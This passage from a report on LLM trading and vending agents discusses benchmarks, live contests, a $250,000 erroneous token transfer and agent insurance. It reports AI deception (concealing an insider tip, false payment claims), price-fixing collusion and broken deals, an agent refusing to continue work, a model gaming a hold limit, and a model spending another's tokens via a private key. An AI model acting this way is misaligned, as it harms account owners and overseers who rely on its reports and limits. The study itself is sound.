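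Shkolnikov ran a more direct test, telling the models either that the manager already knew about the tip or that she didn't. Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. An honest mistake shouldn't depend on what the manager knows. But the effect ranged from 8 to 59 points for Gemma and from 1 to 25 for Qwen depending on how the question was worded, so its size is very uncertain.

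None of this shows that the model has a deceptive aim of its own. The scenario gives the model its role, and the training text contains many stories about dishonest traders. In Shkolnikov's experiment, an instruction to maximize returns made both models more inclined to conceal the tip, even when concealment would forfeit the gains. That looks more like role-play than an attempt to maximize profit. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because checks suggested that the models had not reliably understood that concealment would forfeit the gains.

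The account owner often does not need to know whether the agent lied or made an honest mistake. Ordinary software can attach every message the agent received before a trade to the agent's report, which would expose the tip in either case. The agent's written reasoning is less dependable than this record. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), a simulated market where agents can choose harmful content, a small model called Qwen3-8B acknowledged the harm before every such choice under low pressure, but before only 53 percent of them when its survival was at stake.

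### A vending machine with $500

The trading scenario lasts only a few messages. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether an agent can run a simple business for months. They work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, including unsold goods.

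| Participant | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Each model had five runs. Claude had by far the highest average net worth, but it increased its net worth in only three runs, while o3-mini did so in four. The human result comes from one person who played for five hours, so it doesn't show how much people vary.

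The lowest scores make some failures look harmless. Claude sold nothing in at least one run, but its lowest net worth was $476, well above GPT-4o's average. An agent that stops early loses little more than the daily fee, much like the idle agents in TraderBench.

### Breakdowns after a late delivery

Most breakdowns began with a small mistake about time. A supplier's email gave the expected delivery date, and that morning the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It got an error when it tried to stock the machine, because the delivery came later in the day and it needed to wait a few hours.

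In its shortest run, Claude instead concluded that the system had failed. It misremembered the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the business, and declared the business closed. It then treated the next $2 fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476. For hundreds of messages afterward, it refused to continue, saying the business no longer existed.

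These are state hallucinations, like the phantom Apple shares in TradeTrap, but here one false belief led to others. Nobody had closed the business or stolen from the agent, and it would have corrected its first error if it had checked the inventory again that evening.

Other models failed in similar ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its payment. It sent the supplier increasingly severe threats every day and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after noticing that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to stock the machine.

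A full memory doesn't fully explain why the models stopped selling. On average, Claude stopped 51 days after its memory filled up, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory did. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000. A developer would therefore probably gain more from software that blocks a restocking order until the goods appear in the inventory than from a longer memory.

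### Dishonest suppliers and a full year

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the second version adds dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. An agent can now lose money by believing a supplier's lie as well as by inventing a delivery. Each run is meant to last a simulated year, and the score is the cash balance at the end.

In February 2026, Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By late September, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard was as follows.

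| Model | Average balance over five runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± $1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± $1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± $1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± $1,604 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance, though this figure does not come from a human run. Relative to the average, results now vary much less between runs than they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so complete breakdowns are probably rarer among the leading models. But *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents operate vending machines at several sites, notes that final outcomes do little to explain why agents succeed or fail.

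### Rivals who write to one another

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In a July 2026 contest, the agents all bought drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals to charge at least $2.15. It then charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). If 300 customers would split evenly among three machines charging $2.15 but all buy from a cheaper one, the one-cent cut raises Sol's profit from $65 to $192.

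Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the model won with an average of $11,182. The model has the same average on the leaderboard for agents without rivals, so the figure may not come from the contest.

Many false statements in the Arena are harder to classify than a broken agreement, which is not a hallucination. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), Li, Acquisti and colleagues, including Petersson, studied 2,583 emails from 20 earlier runs with 13 models. They classed 12.6 percent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a proposal to fix prices or a threat. About 65 percent of these were false factual claims.

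Most of the false claims were about the agent's own past actions, including 137 about payments. The agent could have checked all of those payment claims in its bank records, and in 73 percent of cases it had read the records within the previous simulated day. It may have misread or forgotten them, or it may have lied. The main grader found no confirmed intent to deceive in the available reasoning for 131 false claims, while two other graders found four and five cases. But the graders saw only summaries of the reasoning, so they may have missed some. The reasoning did show that the agent knowingly misrepresented things in 69 emails that had looked harmless.

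Telling agents to check first may not be enough. Claims made right after a relevant check were false 44.1 percent of the time, versus 29.1 percent for other claims, perhaps because agents checked more often in complicated situations. Software that compares each claimed payment with the bank records before the email goes out would catch both lies and hallucinations.

### Does financial pressure cause the shop's failures?

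Vending-Bench mainly measures consistency over time and provides little evidence about pressure. Backlund and Petersson changed the daily fee only for GPT-4o mini, with five runs per setting. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100, but a $500 account with no sales would run out by then anyway. With no fee, sales did not increase, because the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. Agents therefore seem able to stall without pressure, though this experiment measured sales rather than false beliefs.

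In the Arena, Li and colleagues found no detectable link between falling revenue and misaligned emails, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be large in either direction. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times as high when inventory was low, which would turn a 10 percent chance into about 15 percent, but this link was weaker with the other two graders. A recent misaligned email from the same rival was a clearer predictor, with odds 1.65 times as high. These are all correlations. For example, an agent that manages its stock badly may also keep poor track of its payments.

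Competition for profit doesn't always lead to misconduct either. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee market, agents that only had to maximize net income showed no misconduct, and none wrote to its rival roaster. A cleaner test of pressure in the vending business would keep the fee, starting cash and rivals the same, add a threat of dismissal to half the runs, and count the false claims about payments in each half.

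## Contests with live prices and real money

In a real market, every trade has someone on the other side who also hopes to profit, whereas a formula decided what each simulated vending machine sold. Several groups have let language models trade at live prices, some with real money. In the second round of Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight models lost about a third of their capital in two weeks. Such contests are good evidence about fees and leverage but too short to measure skill.

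### Why the prices have to be new

A model may already know how old prices moved. *StockBench* (2025) found that GPT-5, without web search, could accurately describe the trend of Apple's share price in 2021. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this knowledge more precisely by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual American stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, a value that could be due to chance. An agent built on this model could therefore do well in a replay of 2022 without any skill at trading.

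The test software can also leak future information. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. appears next to the 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang tried a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and bets on a fall after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 percent per trade with news matched by date, but lost 0.07 percent when Wang released each headline only after its publication time and traded at the next market opening.

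Agents that fetch their own data make similar mistakes. In *BuySideFlow*, Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents investment research tasks with fixed cutoff dates and had experts audit 900 runs. Of the 380 runs that produced the right result, 193 had broken the timing rules.

Live trading avoids both problems. According to Wang, this is why DeepFund, another test of trading agents, has them run a live fund. A replay could avoid the memory problem by using a model trained only on text up to a chosen date, but *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) notes that leading commercial models are generally not available in this form. Live trading can't be rerun, however, so a new model can't enter a past contest, and two agents can be compared fairly only if they traded on the same days.

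### The first season of Alpha Arena

Nof1 ran the first season of its trading contest in October and November 2025 and described the rules in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models received $10,000 each to trade six cryptocurrencies through perpetual futures. These contracts let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with leverage, so a position can be several times larger than the money the trader puts up. Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, and replied with a decision, a confidence score and a plan for closing the position. It had no access to news, tools or a record of its earlier decisions.

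ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances announced by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Reports differ on how much the losing models lost. A later article on the Chinese news site Sina, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), gives Claude's loss as 31 percent instead of 42 and GPT-5's as 63 percent instead of 59. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* also gives 63 percent for GPT-5. With either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28 and 30 percent.

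One trade that Nof1 published in full shows how much leverage can magnify luck. On October 19, Claude had about $10,260 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000, a position of roughly $67,000. Less than 16 hours later, bitcoin reached Claude's target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees. A 2.8 percent rise in bitcoin increased the account by 18 percent. If bitcoin had dropped 1.5 percent, to Claude's planned stop-loss price, the account would have lost about 10 percent.

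By October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trades in the same cryptocurrencies, with similar leverage and frequency, and about 10 percent of the simulations matched the best model's profit. If six random traders each had an independent 10 percent chance, at least one would match that profit 47 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁶). A doubling by the best of six models is therefore weak evidence of skill. Soon after Ross ran the simulation, the market turned and all six models began losing money.

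### Eight models in four contests

Season 1.5 began on November 20, 2025, and covered American technology stocks. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that eight models entered four two-week contests, with $10,000 per model in each. That makes a total of $320,000. According to Sina, the models traded tokens that follow share prices, not the shares themselves. One contest was a baseline, one required defensive trading, one showed each model how its rivals were doing, and one allowed maximum leverage.

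The models lost about a third of the total and made a profit in only six of 32 results. An agent that never traded would have beaten the other 26, but TraderBench's idle agents show that such a result is weak evidence of reliability.

The winner was Grok 4.20, which Nof1 had entered as an unnamed "mystery model". Azhang announced that it had gained 12 percent on average and made a profit in all four contests, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Only two of the other seven models' 28 results were therefore profits. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 results, the chance of some model profiting in all four contests would have been about 1 in 300. But the contests covered the same stocks in the same two weeks, so one lucky bet on the market's direction could have been profitable in all of them. Most of the gain also came from a single contest.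 Sina reports that Grok returned 34.6 percent in the contest with visible rivals, which leaves an average of 4.6 percent for the other three.

In that contest, Grok made 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. As an illustration, suppose each trade is worth $2,000 and costs 0.05 percent, or $1. Qwen would pay $1,418 in fees, about 14 percent of its starting money, and Grok would pay 1.6 percent. Leverage increases the fees because exchanges normally charge them on the whole position. If the average trade were worth $10,000, fees would take 71 percent of Qwen's starting money. An agent can therefore lose heavily without being wrong about any company.

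Trading habits also changed between seasons. According to Sina, Qwen won the first season with only 43 trades in 17 days. Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to add web search, more data and longer reasoning, and Sina reports that the season will focus on models Nof1 builds itself.

### AI-Trader, LiveTradeBench and a count of eleven contests

*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models less ready-made information. Each agent started with current prices, its holdings and a set of tools, and had to search for everything else. The agents traded American and Chinese shares from October 1 to November 7, 2025, and cryptocurrencies from November 1 to 14.

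| Model | American shares | Chinese shares | Cryptocurrencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | +9.56% | +1.31% | −14.80% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +8.39% | −1.23% | −12.18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +3.11% | +0.84% | −15.30% |
| GPT-5 | +1.56% | −3.53% | −16.41% |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.39% | −3.86% | −16.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.06% | −1.53% | −18.63% |
| Market index | +1.87% | +1.65% | −14.30% |

The agents beat the index in four of 18 comparisons. Fan and colleagues conclude that controlling risk matters most for doing well across markets, and that agents beat the index more easily in highly liquid markets such as American shares. Both conclusions are plausible, but a few weeks in each market can't establish them. Qwen3-Max, which won Alpha Arena's first season, came fifth or last in all three of these markets over some of the same weeks. DeepSeek beat the cryptocurrency index partly by keeping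 up to 41 percent of its account in cash while prices fell, so its lead may be due more to how much it invested than to what it bought.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) also gives agents live prices and news, and its software is free for other researchers. According to Wang, its test lasted 50 days, longer than either contest above.

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 such contests. According to Bloomberg, at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. A profitable winner is nearly guaranteed when enough models take part. If eight models each have an independent 25 percent chance of profiting by luck, at least one will do so 90 percent of the time. The median is more informative because one lucky model can't change it much. But contests held in the same months partly share the same market, so the 11 results are not independent.

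### How long it takes to separate skill from luck

Dividing a strategy's average excess return by its uncertainty gives the t-statistic. The usual minimum for ruling out luck is 2, as in the four-month example earlier, and the t-statistic grows only with the square root of time:

t ≈ S × √T,

where S is the yearly Sharpe ratio and T is the number of years observed. Two weeks is 1/26 of a year, so an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of only about 0.2.

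| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Expected t-statistic after two weeks | Time needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 16 years |
| 1 | 0.2 | 4 years |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 year |
| 3 | 0.6 | About 5 months |

After four years, an agent with a true ratio of 1 would still fall short of 2 about half the time, because 2 is only the expected value. Reaching 2 in two weeks would take a ratio of about 10. Measuring the account every three minutes instead of every day barely helps, because the average return depends on where the account starts and ends.

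Repeated runs give a better idea of how much luck contributes. Wang ran six small and mid-size models 91 times in replays of 2020, 2022 and 2026. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run isn't enough to rank most of them.

Wang also separated each return into the part that came from holding the market and favoring certain kinds of stock, such as growth companies, and a remainder called alpha. Alpha is a common measure of skill at choosing stocks. The first part accounted for 78 percent of the return in the median run, and no run had an alpha clearly different from zero. This alone is weak evidence, because an alpha below roughly 14 percent a year would be too small to detect in a single run. The average alpha across all runs is more convincing, at −2.3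 percent a year with an uncertainty range of −4.7 to +0.1 percent.

The agents' 9,101 trades also performed about as well as trades in random stocks from the same sectors on the same days. All six models might have memorized what happened in 2020 and 2022, which should have helped them, so their lack of alpha is a bad sign. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which Wang did not test.

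The exchange records exactly how much an agent paid in fees, so two weeks is long enough to show that an agent trades too much, but not whether it chooses its trades well.

### Losses with and without a false belief

In Nof1's early trials, trading costs affected the results more than anything else. The models kept taking tiny gains that fees erased. Nof1 reduced the problem by asking the models for fewer, larger positions and a written plan for closing each one. An agent can know the exact fee and still trade too often, so these losses can occur without hallucination.

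Nof1's logs also contain clear misreadings. The company first listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them from oldest to newest, even though the prompt stated the order. If the list is 110, 105, 100, the price is rising, but a model that reads it backward will treat it as falling and may bet against it. This error is a hallucination because it contradicts the model's own input, and no adversary was involved. Reversing the list fixed the immediate error.

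A small version of Qwen 3 made a calculation error that a calculator would have prevented. It entered a position at 4,463.7 with a profit target of 0.5 percent, but wrote the target price as 4,477.47 instead of about 4,486. It later flagged the mismatch but, after some hesitation, kept the position.

Claude's profitable bitcoin trade also rested partly on a doubtful claim. One of Claude's reasons for buying was a recovery from "oversold", a term traders usually apply when an indicator called the relative strength index is below 30. The lowest of the ten four-hour readings in the prompt was 35.8. Claude may have used the word loosely, but nobody would have questioned the claim after seeing the trade's 18 percent gain.

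The logs from AI-Trader are harder to classify. On October 10, DeepSeek read about threatened American tariffs on Chinese goods and moved money from technology into safer shares and cash, which reduced its losses when the market fell. Before Chinese shares rose on October 24, it moved into defensive shares after reading a report of a "structural slow bull" market, and missed much of the gain. Fan and colleagues praise the first decision as sound reasoning and blame the second on relying on one unverified report. The lack of corroboration was a weakness, but they don't show that the report was false. Their verdicts seem to depend partly on what the market did next, because the agent made a similar defensive move both times.

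A researcher could measure how much money a model's false claims cost by checking every factual claim in its reasoning against its prompt, then adding up the gains and losses on trades that relied on a false one. Alpha Arena's first season suits this method because the prompt contained all the current market data the model received. According to Sina, Nof1 also published the prompts, reasoning and orders from season 1.5. The researcher would need the full reasoning, not just the short explanation attached to an order. In one trial, for example, Nof1 limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's reasoning included complaints about the limit, but it submitted a token change of plan with a neutral explanation, then went back to holding.

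The confidence scores are a poor substitute for such a check. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but the scores had no apparent relation to their trading results. A developer therefore shouldn't use them as p in the break-even formula.

### Whether better software would help

Azhang told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software and data around them, often called a harness. He thinks they are good at research and at finding the right tools, but bad at judging how much weight to give signals such as analyst ratings or insider transactions. As a result, they mistime trades, get the size of trades wrong and trade too often.

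Some evidence suggests that the software around the model matters. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), a two-month live test, changing the agent's design affected the results more than changing the model. Wang found that one instruction to keep 30 percent of the account in cash when markets were uncertain or falling reduced Luna's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and its maximum drawdown by 9.4 points. Reordering Nof1's price list eliminated a false belief.

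But making an agent more careful is easier than giving it an advantage over other investors. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, their average return fell by 0.3 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing the headlines with news about other companies made no clear difference either. More data may therefore not help an agent that can't use it well.

Azhang also has a commercial reason to blame the harness, because Nof1 is building a system for retail traders to create their own agents. He could blame the harness for almost any loss unless Nof1 runs the same models with the old and new harnesses during the same weeks. If season 2 changes the models, data and tools together, better results won't show which change helped.

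Public contests may also miss the best agents. Moran expects the same agents to do better inside a hedge fund, with private research and better order execution. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no trading agent with a lasting advantage. He argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that anyone who finds one will probably keep quiet, because trading on it pays better than publicity. His argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't test it.

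### The comparison with human fund managers

Bloomberg points out that most actively managed funds also do worse than the broad market. This comparison somewhat favors the agents, because a fund that returns 7 percent when the index returns 8 has still made money for its investors. The models in season 1.5 lost about a third of their capital in two weeks. But Nof1 let the models use leverage and ran a contest that encouraged it, which few ordinary funds would do. A fair comparison would give human traders the same data and leverage over the same two weeks.

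The agents share some habits with people, such as selling low and buying back late. In the replay of the 2020 crash, Wang's agents held 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14 percent at its lowest point and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Individual models also have persistent preferences, and a preference for betting on rising prices can easily look like skill in a rising market. Azhang found that Claude mostly bet on rising prices in season 1.5, while Gemini readily bet on falls and Qwen readily used high leverage.

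Forecasts with a verifiable answer avoid some of these problems. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models, gives ten models company filings, analyst forecasts and up to ten web searches, then asks them to predict company earnings. Bloomberg reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 percent of the time in the fourth quarter of 2025. This figure needs a baseline before it can be judged better than the trading results. If 68 percent of the estimates moved up that quarter, a program that always answered "up" would have done just as well.

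## Losses in actual use and who bears them

In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens but sent about $250,000 worth. The cause was apparently a state hallucination. Several brokers have since opened their platforms to customers' agents, under terms that make customers bear the losses from their agents' mistakes. Researchers have proposed a form of insurance, but failures are hard to insure against when adversaries can make them more frequent.

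### The $250,000 tip

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent Lobstar Wilde as an experiment. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave it $50,000 in Solana (SOL), a cryptocurrency, and told it to make no mistakes on the way to $1 million. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet 5 percent of the supply, or more than 50 million tokens. The agent began routinely sending small amounts of LOBSTAR to users who asked for help.

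One user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, a little over $300, for treatment. The agent sent the user all of its LOBSTAR tokens.

Reports differ on what the tokens were worth. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* values them at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $442,000 after the story spread and the price rose. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 for the time of the transfer. The agent's post mentioned a quarter of a million dollars, which supports the lower figure. Both figures overstate what the agent could have got by selling the tokens quickly. The recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens.

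Neither account reports that he returned anything. But the publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR, and fees from that trading went to the agent's wallet, which reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. The mistake may therefore have cost Pash little, and some traders suspected it was a publicity stunt.

### What the agent believed

According to SolanaFloor's summary of an explanation Pash later published, the agent's session crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash stopped the software from saving the agent's recent memory. After the restart, the agent still had its personality files and long-term notes, but it no longer had a record of its balance or of the 52 million tokens that strangers had given it. It still had its usual method for giving tips, which was to buy some tokens and send them on. It bought a small amount, checked its balance, found 52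 million tokens, treated them as the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

At the lower valuation, $300 would have bought about 64,000 tokens, so the agent's balance was roughly 800 times the size of the new purchase. If Pash is right, this was a state hallucination, because the agent's record of the purchase did not support what it believed about the balance. The error became possible when a software failure erased the agent's memory, and there was no transfer limit to contain the loss. The user may also have deceived the agent by inventing an uncle, but that would explain only the $300 the agent meant to send.

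Reading the current balance, as suggested for the phantom Halden shares, would not have helped here, because the agent read its balance correctly but was wrong about where the tokens came from. Ordinary software could have prevented the loss by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it, or by blocking any tip above $500.

Outsiders can check on the blockchain how many tokens left the wallet and how many the agent had bought just before. Pash's account is the only source for the crash, the lost memory and what the agent believed. ITC.ua mentions another explanation, one user's guess that the software misread millions of tokens as thousands. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the transfer to a misread request. Pash's version is more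 convincing, mainly because it explains why the agent sent exactly its whole balance. The agent's own statements are less useful, because it wrote that it had tried to send four dollars when the user had asked for 4 SOL, about 80 times as much.

### Two cases with other causes

An ITC.ua headline attributes a loss of nearly $1.8 million at Moonwell, a blockchain-based financial service, to an error in code written by Claude Opus 4.6. If that is correct, it was an ordinary software failure, in which the model wrote part of a program that later lost the money without an agent deciding on each transaction. The natural fix would be to test the code before using it, whether or not the model hallucinated while writing it.

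The second case was a permission failure. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model ran out of test tokens during a coding task, searched 362 wallet addresses and used a private key to spend another person's tokens. The tokens had no market value, so nobody lost money, but OpenAI classified the act as unauthorized use. The model could do this without any false belief because it had access to a key that it should not have been able to use.

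These cases are probably a poor guide to which losses are common. Lobstar Wilde had thousands of followers and a wallet that anyone could inspect, but if a customer's agent invents a contract and buys Halden shares, the customer sees an ordinary losing trade and may never learn why the agent made it.

### Agents at ordinary brokerages

In late May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents. At launch, agents could trade only shares, but Robinhood (2026) promised options, cryptocurrencies and futures later. It also introduced a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit that only the customer can change. An agent trades in an account separate from the customer's main portfolio and can use only the money deposited there, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026).

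The Information, a technology news site, reports that no person has to approve each trade and that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. The number had roughly doubled by September, to the more than 150,000 cited earlier. Even if each account belonged to a different customer, 150,000 accounts would represent only about 0.5 percent of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. The number of accounts doesn't show how much money the agents manage or how many trade regularly.

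Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also introduced AI trading agents in 2026. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the published terms of all five companies and found that each leaves the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

| Company | What the customer accepts | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk of the agent's trades; Robinhood doesn't supervise or audit the agent | Separate account, a notification for each trade, disconnection at any time |
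| Public | Sole responsibility for checking the instructions and whether the strategy is suitable | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi | The final decision on every trade | Customer sets the rules in advance and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase | Full responsibility for trading, although outputs may be inaccurate | |

Robinhood's separate account is probably the most useful of these safeguards, because it limits losses whether the agent hallucinates, acts on a forged press release or miscalculates an order. A customer who deposits $2,000 in it can't lose a $200,000 portfolio because the agent hallucinated a position. This protection could weaken once agents trade futures, since leveraged positions can lose more than the deposit unless the broker closes them in time. A notification helps less, because it arrives after the trade, but the customer could still stop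 the agent before it makes several more trades based on the same false information.

Robinhood's support staff can also compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. The comparison would expose an order for 250 shares when the customer asked for 25. It would be less useful if the customer had only told the agent to "find good companies" and the agent bought Halden because of an invented contract.

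The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or a trade the customer didn't intend, as Finder points out. It protects up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, but only when a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing.

### A proposal to insure agents' tasks

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a different way to divide the losses, the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS). They argue that better models make failures rarer but can't guarantee that a particular task will succeed, so users need a contract that settles in advance who pays. Three of the seven authors work for t54.ai or Virtuals, companies that would benefit from more trade between agents. But the need seems real. *SoK* cites an unaudited estimate that agents on the Virtuals platform had paid one another more than $3 million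 without escrow, in which a third party holds a payment until the work is done.

Under ARS, escrow is enough if the user risks only the fee, as with a written report. If the agent needs the user's money before anyone can check the result, as in trading, the user can also buy insurance from an underwriter, a company that takes on the risk for a price. In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

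1. Andy and the company providing the agent agree on the task, the deadline and a fee of $2, and both sign the agreement.
2. Andy pays the $2 into escrow.
3. The provider asks an underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter demands a premium of $0.20 from Andy and a deposit of $1, called collateral, from the provider.
4. If both accept, the system releases the $10. If either refuses, the task goes ahead only if Andy signs that he accepts the full risk himself.
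5. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the task succeeded, the provider receives the fee and gets its collateral back.
7. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back. If the contract covers that type of failure, he can also claim his loss up to an agreed limit.

Suppose the agent loses all $10 in a covered failure and the limit is $10. Andy receives $1 from the provider's collateral and $9 from the underwriter, so he loses only the $0.20 premium instead of the $10 he would lose without cover.

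ARS also has a simpler safeguard, which releases money only if the amount and destination match the signed agreement. A similar rule in Lobstar Wilde's wallet would have blocked the large transfer without any insurance. The insurance fits that case poorly, because Pash both built the agent and supplied its money, so there was no separate provider to post collateral.

Failure would be much harder to define for an agent that chooses investments. A receipt can prove that the agent bought Halden shares, but not that its reason for buying was true. If the contract covered every losing trade, the underwriter would be insuring market risk, but if it covered only hallucinations, the evaluator would have to check the agent's reasoning against its sources. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure hallucination in money.

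### How the insurance did in a simulation

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 tasks with an average failure rate of 15 percent. They chose these numbers to test the mechanism, not to match real agents. The underwriter set its premium as

premium = estimated chance of failure × (money at risk − collateral) × (1 + markup).

By this formula, Andy's premium of $0.20 would correspond to a failure rate of about 2.2 percent with no markup (0.20 / 9).

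| Underwriter's estimates and markup | Tasks for which users chose cover | Reduction in users' losses | Underwriter's final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, no markup | 44.6% | 61% | −$1,412 |
| Accurate, 100% markup | 12.6% | 24% | Above zero |
| Misses every failure, no markup | 82.0% | Up to 91% | −$67,483 |

Hua and colleagues conclude from the first row that an underwriter needs a markup to survive. This is sensible, but the $1,412 loss is weak evidence for it. With accurate estimates and no markup, their formulas give an expected profit of zero, so the loss could be bad luck in one run.

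The reductions in users' losses are also overstated, because the calculation leaves out the premiums users pay and treats every covered user as fully repaid, even after the underwriter has run out of money. In the last row, the underwriter judges every task to be safe, so it charges no premium and most users choose cover. A real underwriter that owed $67,483 more than it had could not pay all those claims.

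The collateral requirement also reduced the number of failures by 12 to 23 percent when the underwriter's estimates were accurate, mostly because some providers refused to post collateral and some users then canceled the task. This makes the market safer, but a reliable provider with little cash may also lose business.

### Pricing a failure rate that adversaries can change

In the simulation, each provider's failure rate stays the same whatever the insurance covers, but an adversary could raise a real agent's rate.

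Suppose an underwriter insures an agent that fails on 1 percent of $1,000 tasks and loses the full amount each time. The expected payout is $10 per task, and with a 50 percent markup the premium is $15. Then an adversary finds a type of false story that succeeds 48 percent of the time, the rate at which Wang and Saxena's agent made the intended trade. If the adversary attacks only 1.1 percent of tasks, the expected payout rises above $15 and the underwriter loses money on average. The underwriter would need data from a very large number of past tasks to notice the change early, and the adversary could switch to another kind of story once the premium rose.

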